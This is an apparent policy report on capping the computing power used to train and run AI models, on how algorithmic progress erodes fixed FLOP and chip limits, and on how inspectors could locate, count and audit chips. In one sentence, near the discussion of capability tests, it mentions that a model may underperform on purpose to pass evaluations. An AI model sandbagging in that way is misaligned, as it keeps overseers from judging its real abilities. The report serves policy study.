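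Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspections could keep up with millions of robots. Humanoids are still some way from those numbers, but production is growing fast. In March 2026, Agibot announced that it had produced its 10,000th humanoid, only three months after its 5,000th.

Regulators would not need to examine every robot. The FCC already authorises devices by model, and a factory that makes 10,000 copies of a robot gives them all the same motors. A laboratory could test a few copies, and inspectors could buy others from shops to check that the manufacturer had not changed the parts.

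Software is harder to regulate because an update can change every robot of a model overnight. Ingold suggests copying the US Food and Drug Administration, which can approve certain kinds of software change in advance so that manufacturers need not apply for each one. This would work for companies that describe their updates accurately, but it would not detect a robot that a criminal had assembled from legal parts. Vermeer and colleagues expect some people to build such robots.

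## What a compute cap counts and where it is set

Proposals to limit the computing power behind large models, including those that could direct robots from a data centre, cap three different quantities:

- the total work that goes into training a model, in FLOP;
- the rate at which a finished model runs, in FLOP/s;
- the number of AI chips that anyone may keep together without supervision, in H100-equivalents.

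A company with 100,000 H100s could break a cap on chips just by installing them. It would break a cap on training compute only after training on them for some time, and a cap on inference compute only when it ran a model on most of them at once. The chip cap is the easiest to inspect, because inspectors can count chips even when they are idle. It is also the crudest, because it includes chips used for other work, such as weather forecasting.

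### Why limit computing power

Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border. Keep the Future Human argues that computing power, by contrast, is easy to count and audit once good rules exist, and that large amounts of it are scarce and expensive. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, not including the building and electricity.

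The chips also come from very few companies. According to MIRI's 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips need. China's own emerging supply chain weakens the argument a little.

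MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but it settles for limiting computing power because developers can estimate the FLOP before training, while nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute. MIRI's precedent is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the industry has no consistent way to measure and record the computing it uses, and that even divisions of one large company may count differently. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work.

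### Three proposals, a thousandfold apart

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first full drafts of a compute cap. Aguirre and MIRI published theirs in 2025.

| Proposal | Training prohibited | Duties begin | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Human-level AI prohibited at any size |
| MIRI | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites |
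| Aguirre | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | Inference above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s prohibited |

Miotti treats the two thresholds as imperfect proxies for capability. Member states would review them at least once a year and would have to lower them as algorithms improved. The draft forbids states from developing, possessing or using a system above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have made GPT-4 illegal even though it was already on sale.

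MIRI would leave existing models in use. It chose a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> because that is slightly below what developers were using in August 2025 for models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI expects models below that level to be safe with the algorithms available then, and wants a margin in case algorithms improve. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and MIRI thinks a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

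The lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP deals with models that people already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and many of their developers had published the weights. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could forbid large modifications to the models.

Monitoring would start at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which MIRI considers too much for a hobbyist to reach by accident. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any larger run in writing before it could start. The agency would learn from these runs how fast algorithms were improving.

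MIRI set the limit at 16 chips because few individuals own that many and clusters get harder to find as they get smaller. It considers a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably easy, is unsure about 1,000, and expects anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection, or work on the same job over a network. A building could therefore legally hold two standard eight-chip servers but not three.

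Aguirre's figure is a thousand times higher because his cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. MIRI wants to halt progress before AGI, so it needs a limit that affects developers immediately. When Aguirre wrote, in March 2025, 10<sup>27</sup> was more than anyone had used to train a model, so his cap would not have made any existing system illegal. He accepts that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and relies on liability and licensing to prevent it instead.

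### What goes into the total

The three proposals count different things. A chip can calculate with 32-bit numbers or with less precise 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, and it performs more operations per second when the numbers are less precise. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now train mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most of their work would not count. MIRI closes this gap by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

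Aguirre would leave the details to a standards body, which would need to address numerical precision. He equates 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100 only if it computes at much lower precision.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include every computation that could have changed the result, even if it was done earlier on a different model. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the small model's total includes the training of both. Trial models that people looked at and discarded do not count.

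This rule stops a developer from hiding a huge training run behind a small product, but it would be very hard to apply to ordinary training data. The count goes back through any AI-produced text to the point where a person made a significant change. A lot of web text now comes from chatbots, and a developer who collects it cannot tell which chatbot wrote each page or how much a person edited it. Taken literally, the rule would add the computing power used to train all those chatbots to the total.

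MIRI's definition is simpler and does not expressly count the computing used for a teacher model. A developer could therefore use an existing model whose training exceeded the limit to train a new one under it, although inspectors could refuse permission if the new run exceeded 10<sup>22</sup>.

Aguirre's inference cap has a similar difficulty. For a model running steadily, he approximates the rate of computation by the speed of the whole cluster. If the cluster meant every chip behind a chatbot, a popular service could break the cap by handling many unrelated conversations at once. His full definition is fairer because it counts only the computation behind a particular series of outputs, but the provider would have to show which chips had worked on which conversation.

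The cap is also loose if its purpose is to let people keep up. A language model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so a model with a trillion active weights could produce 50 million tokens a second at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. A person reading five tokens a second without sleep would need nearly four months to read one second's output.

### How long the chips would take

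In training, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of its rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and reach 10<sup>22</sup> after 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Training FLOP | Rule at this level | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
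|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI's monitoring begins | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI's limit on further training of existing models | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI's and Miotti's prohibitions | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU duties; Aguirre's reporting | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California's duties | 500 years | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre's prohibition | 5,000 years | 290 days |

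MIRI's own estimates are shorter, 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> and two years for 10<sup>24</sup>, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and chips running at 50% of capacity. Either way, the chip limit makes it impractical to train a prohibited model from scratch on unmonitored chips.

The chip limit does much less to prevent people from modifying existing models. On MIRI's assumptions, someone with 16 H100s could download an open-weight model and train it for another 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days. MIRI would have to allow fewer than two chips to make that as slow as training a new model up to the training limit. MIRI says the chip limit might have to fall to eight.

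A large data centre, by contrast, could exceed MIRI's prohibition threshold overnight, so inspectors would have to be on site before the work began.

### Where current models stand

The largest publicly known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, half of Aguirre's cap. It also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

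Anthropic has used less compute than many people assumed. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The forum user backslashN adds that this includes the later stages of training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). McCandlish's figure covers only released models, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased ones, the newest clearly more capable than anything it sells.

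In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3×10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5.0, one of the larger Claude models. He guesses that an even larger model, which Anthropic has delayed training until January 2027, will take 1.5×10<sup>27</sup>, which would exceed Aguirre's cap.

OpenAI may be close to the cap too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to train GPT-6, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). These chips are more than twice as fast as H100s, so 100,000 of them could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about four months. How long they ran is not public, and laboratories usually keep their computing totals secret.

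Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much computing a model took. Where a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI works backwards from the model's test scores to the computing it probably took. That is reasonable for a rough count of large models, but it will overestimate the computing used by a developer that trains unusually efficiently, as Anthropic believes it does. Such estimates also can't help show that computing power tracks ability, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

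### Laws that set a threshold and forbid nothing

The compute thresholds already in law are much milder than these proposals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

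California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their assessments of those risks. Under either law, a company that meets its duties can train a model of any size.

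Most of this year's Claude models fall below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. McCandlish thinks that this threshold alone will miss capable models, and says it has already kept an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face from being covered by the rules. Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors', which makes the recommendation more credible.

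The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, lies between these laws and a cap. Developers above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, would have to have their models, security and management audited. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

### Whether computing power tracks danger

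Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Either link can fail, and the figures from Anthropic are evidence against the first. Grok 4 took more than five times as much computing as most of the 2026 Claude models, yet some of those models later advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. More computing still tends to improve a model if the developer changes nothing else, but the amount used is a poor way to compare models from different companies or years.

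The second step fails for small specialised models that could do great harm. Epoch AI estimates that the protein model AlphaFold 2 took about 3×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, which is about a seven-thousandth of GPT-4's total, rather than the hundred-thousandth that Aguirre gives. That is enough compute to trigger duties under Miotti's draft, but it falls below the thresholds for MIRI's monitoring and Aguirre's reporting. AlphaFold itself is useful and fairly safe, but MIRI's training limits would also let somebody use the same amount of compute, without asking permission, to train a model that was expert at making viruses more infectious. The American executive order of 2023 tried to address this by setting its reporting threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the level for other models, but a model trained with as much compute as AlphaFold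 2 would still have fallen below it.

Lowering the threshold for everyone would cover many harmless models. Epoch AI warns that its projections may miss three quarters of the published models above levels like 10<sup>23</sup>, so a regulator would not know how many developers to expect. It makes more sense to regulate dangerous biology models by their subject and restrict access to the data they need.

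MIRI's limit, had it been in force earlier, would also have prevented all of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. None of them caused a catastrophe, and MIRI itself would let people go on using them. MIRI can answer that a safety margin is supposed to exclude some safe systems, as a speed limit stops some drivers who would not have crashed. How good that answer is depends on whether the reader thinks the next few models could be fatal or the danger is remote.

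### A backstop or a test

Capability tests avoid both kinds of error, because they could catch a small model that is expert in virology and leave a large, harmless one alone. They would also remain relevant if developers found ways to train with less computing. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as at the size of a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His outline for legislation relies on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of progress.

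But testers can fail to ask the right question, better software around a model can bring out abilities that the tests missed, and a model may do badly on purpose. Testing also happens after a model has been trained. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody can steal it, and MIRI argues that governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. The case for a cap as what Aguirre calls a "hard backstop" is that it applies before a dangerous model exists and does not depend on the tests being right.

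OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure in between: pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Under his proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A loss limit would take account of better algorithms, which a FLOP limit misses. However, Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write programs and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could make its model much more capable in that stage while staying within the limit.

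A regulator could use a low FLOP threshold to decide which models to test, use the results to decide what developers may do with those models, and keep a cap in reserve in case the tests failed. The cap would be useful only if it were set below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not have stopped any of the Claude models that McCandlish described, which took less than a tenth of that, while MIRI's cap would probably have stopped them all.

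## Whether a fixed cap keeps limiting capability

MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would rule out the leading models of 2026, but it would limit capability less each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data.

The effect compounds. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows whatever would take C × g<sup>t</sup> FLOP today, which is the cap's effective compute. If g is 3, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has an effective compute of 2.7×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after three years, so a developer who obeyed it could build what would take 27 times the legal limit today.

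MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites loosens in the same way. To stop the permitted chips from becoming more useful for training, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year, and it would fall below one chip after about two and a half years.

Something like this has already happened with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training computation. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have allowed the newer model but not the older one.

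### Why estimates of the yearly gain range from 3 to 60

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, who works at MIRI, reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. The choice of figure makes an enormous difference to a fixed cap:

| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute of a 10<sup>24</sup> cap after one year | After three years | Time until a 16-chip limit must fall below one chip |
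|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3×10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 6×10<sup>24</sup> | 2.2×10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 1.6×10<sup>25</sup> | 4.1×10<sup>27</sup> | 1 year |
| 60 | 6×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2×10<sup>29</sup> | 8 months |

The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate therefore leaves out what developers have learned about the later stages of training, including how to train models to reason.

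The figure of 6 is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on a single capability scale. On that scale, multiplying the training computation by about 2.7 (the constant e) raises a model's score by 0.168. Better algorithms raise the score by 0.297 a year with no extra computation. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, so a year of better algorithms raises the score as much as multiplying the computation by e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about six. According to Scher, the 0.168 depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

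Scher's own method relies less on statistics. For each of a dozen levels on an index of test scores, he found the first model to reach that level and then each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The computation needed fell by a factor of about 2 a year at one level and about 30,000 a year at another. The median factor was 16, and a weighted average was about 60.

The 30,000 figure is hard to take seriously. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less computation. Scher accepts that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. After a reader objected that Grok 3 and one of the Llama models were driving the results, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Newer models may also be better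 prepared for the tests, and they often do more computation per answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was.

Scher measures how fast developers match an ability that somebody has already achieved, which is slightly different from how fast they reach a new one. Developers who are catching up can learn from the earlier model, or at least know that the ability is possible. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so their progress may be slower.

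Both rates matter for a cap. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a model as good as Grok 4 would fit under the limit in a little under six years. If it falls 20-fold a year, as Scher expects for the near future, that would take about two years. Developers who wanted to go beyond today's models would then have to advance at the frontier rate. Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> is already above the compute used to train any known model, so the frontier rate matters from the start.

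Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but says "the evidence looks pretty shoddy". Some estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are lower, at 2 to 6. A treaty drafter could reasonably plan for 10 but would be unwise to write any of these numbers into a schedule that nobody could revise.

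### Learning from a stronger model

Distilling a small model from a large one can save a great deal of computation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training computation. People usually leave the larger model's computation out of the small model's total, so part of the measured gain comes from that omission.

MIRI's definition has the same gap, so a developer permitted to do a training run just under the cap could use an existing teacher model that took hundreds of times more computation to train. This source of progress should eventually run out, because a student model can approach its teacher's capability but seldom gets far beyond it by copying, and nobody will be training stronger teachers if the cap holds.

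### More computation for each answer

A cap on training compute does not cover the computing a model does after training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute.

Teaching a model to reason takes more training. If the model already existed, MIRI's lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to that training, but the cap may not be much of an obstacle. Scher believes that, for most of the models he studied, the later stages of training took less than a tenth of the computation of pretraining. For a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the most MIRI would allow.

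A model that does extra work on each question needs more computing power to run. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison is smaller but costs more to use because it writes much longer answers. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only after an enormous amount of work on each question, only a large cluster could run it that way, and inspectors would already be watching large clusters.

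A fixed limit on inference speed also restricts capability less over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On average, then, each FLOP/s could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a limit set in FLOP/s, such as Aguirre's, would not have accounted for that increase.

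Better methods for training one model across several sites would weaken the chip limit further, because a developer could combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

Hardware also improves, though more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI paper, estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. This lets more people reach a cap set in FLOP, though it does not loosen the cap itself, because an operation counts the same on any chip. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 five years later, and inspectors would have many more buyers to watch.

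The price of using AI has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

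It would be a mistake to put 13 into the formula for effective compute, because Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to run a model. That price can fall because chips get cheaper, the model is smaller, or the company accepts a lower profit. Profit seems to matter, since the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, but by only 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as Scher quotes it, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and allowing for cheaper hardware, it found a fall of about threefold a year.

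Falling prices still matter for misuse, because harmful uses of existing models could become far cheaper even if everyone complied with a cap on training. On those figures, $100 would have bought about 330 answers from o3 and now buys 250,000 of the same standard from Luna.

### Lowering the cap

The obvious response is to lower the cap as methods improve, which MIRI's treaty lets its members do. If g is 3, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> has to fall to 3.7×10<sup>22</sup> within three years to hold capability steady. If g is 10, it has to fall to 10<sup>21</sup>, which is less than was used to train AlphaFold 2. Each reduction would restrict more universities and small companies, most of them with harmless projects, and prohibit work that was legal the year before.

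Inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Barnett argues that regulation based on computing power would probably become infeasible if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. A more speculative danger is that an entirely new approach to AI could need so little computation that the thresholds become useless before anyone can revise them.

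Nobody knows g well enough to set the reductions in advance. The agency could instead test models trained just under the cap and lower the cap when they became too capable, but by then at least one model that was too capable would already have been trained.

### Limiting how people run models

Governments could also limit inference. Barnett considers this much harder than limiting training, because a model that takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Copies would also be hard to rule out. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, and a state that deleted a model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

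The plan in *The Closing Window* therefore leaves people free to run existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous, and focuses on stopping anyone from training dangerous ones. If somebody trained a dangerous model anyway, inspectors would have to detect forbidden work or check that chips ran only approved models, even in small clusters. A hospital that kept a model on its own eight-chip server to protect patients' records might have to move the model to a monitored data centre.

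### Restricting research

MIRI also wants to slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

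If a cap loosens 16-fold in a year, a treaty without research limits gives governments very little time. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments can also repeal a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, but a useful method is almost impossible to take back once people know it.

Relatively few people can now advance the most capable AI, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states are unlikely to show inspectors their classified projects. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

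Restricting research into more efficient training methods raises serious objections about scientific freedom. Banning an experiment with a dangerous virus prevents a direct hazard, but a more efficient way to train a neural network harms nobody by itself. Scientists would have to explain their ideas to officials, and a government could use these interviews to silence particular researchers. Efficient methods also benefit hospitals and universities that cannot afford much computing.

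The ban's scope would be hard to define. An official could classify the pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues as research into specialised AI, which most of these proposals are meant to encourage, or as research into efficiency, which MIRI wants to restrict. Filtering training data raises the same difficulty, because developers do it both to remove dangerous subjects and to get better results from the same computation.

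Governments have tried to suppress scientific ideas before. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A training method would be even harder to contain, since anybody with suitable chips could try it, while very few people who read about a hydrogen bomb could build one.

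MIRI concedes in its paper that such a ban may be "controversial and normally a bad idea" (quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*), but defends it by arguing that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could accept that argument, but someone who thinks the risk is remote has little reason to.

### Whether a cap would slow research by itself

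Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the ban may be less necessary than MIRI does, because some of the best methods help only when used with a lot of computation. If so, a cap on training also slows algorithmic progress.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10<sup>16</sup>, and the gap kept widening. Most of the smaller improvements they tested had no such pattern and added little. According to Forethought, the changes to the Transformer since 2017 would have multiplied its efficiency by 3.5 if their separate gains had combined fully,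 but together they multiplied it by only 1.3.

Forethought then uses the paper's projections to estimate that if nobody had trained a model with more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. That is about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, MIRI's cap would loosen about sevenfold in three years instead of 27-fold. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate would be lower still without another discovery of that size.

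Gundlach and colleagues' results are uncertain because the team ran its experiments with at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and projected the results to 10<sup>23</sup>. The team also did not test the later stages of training or better data, which Epoch AI thinks probably explains why models improved over the year before its February article even though training computation hardly grew. Nobody has shown whether the gains from reasoning training depend on scale in the same way, though Forethought expects them to.

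MIRI's cap is also a million times higher than the 10<sup>18</sup> in Forethought's calculation, and developers have already trained models with far more computing power than it allows. They would still know which methods work at that scale after a treaty took effect.

A cap on each training run would not limit the number of experiments either. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish nearly 350 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a day. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Under a cap, nobody could find out which ones would fail, so research would probably slow, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

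*AI 2040* proposes the opposite policy, which would let the largest training runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because more computation makes good methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

Methods that become more efficient at larger scale could also make it more dangerous to end a cap suddenly. A technique that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three under the cap might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger run. If a government broke the treaty after ten years, it could apply everything researchers had learned in the meantime to a run of any size, and its first model might be far more capable than anyone expected.

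## Verifying limits on computing power

An agency that enforces a cap on computing power has to find the chips, count them, determine what they are used for and confirm that none are hidden. Inspectors could start some of this work now if governments gave them access, but the methods that rely least on trust are the furthest from being ready.

### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. A government that wanted to cheat could spread a training run over many small buildings, but its chips would still have to come from the same few manufacturers.

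A registry would record the owner of each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. No worldwide registry exists, though public records already reveal a good deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, partly because it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

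Some chips are missing because people smuggle them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and South-East Asian middlemen. American officials have hidden trackers in some suspect shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Hiding trackers helps to build a criminal case but would not work for millions of chips.

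A cheaper method uses the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. A slow network makes the chip seem further away than it is. Signals from several servers narrow the area. The method depends on keeping the chip's secret key safe, because someone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place.

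CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) judges that these timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's significant shortcomings. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

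The American chip industry's trade association has called tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). It covers about 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has given no start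 date for the requirement.

Existing location reporting lets a chip manufacturer check on its customers. A treaty between rivals would need stronger verification, because a government with its own laboratories could take the chips apart.

### Counting the declared chips

Counting chips needs no new technology; the hard part is getting permission to inspect data centres. MIRI's *Summary* describes how inspectors would visit the centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure that no chips left.

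Inspectors could check the contents of servers by opening a random sample. As with records of drone strikes, a few dozen checks would probably reveal a problem that affected one in 20. The sample would probably not reveal that a handful of servers were missing, so inspectors would also need to scan every serial number.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip did and shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. The agency then has to check that the log is accurate.

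One way is to repeat some of the work. In outline:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and sends the agency a digital fingerprint of each copy.
2. The agency later picks a few intervals at random.
3. A trusted computer starts from the copy at the beginning of an interval, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the copy saved at the end.

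A match is strong evidence that the operator did the declared training, though the agency still has to check that the declared work accounts for the chips' time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says these protocols still need research, since nobody has shown they are secure against a determined cheat. They also need a computer that both governments trust with the model.

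The chips' electricity supply gives independent evidence. In April, Ansari cited software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but said nobody had systematically tested it against operators who tried to hide what they were doing. Researchers have since published such tests.

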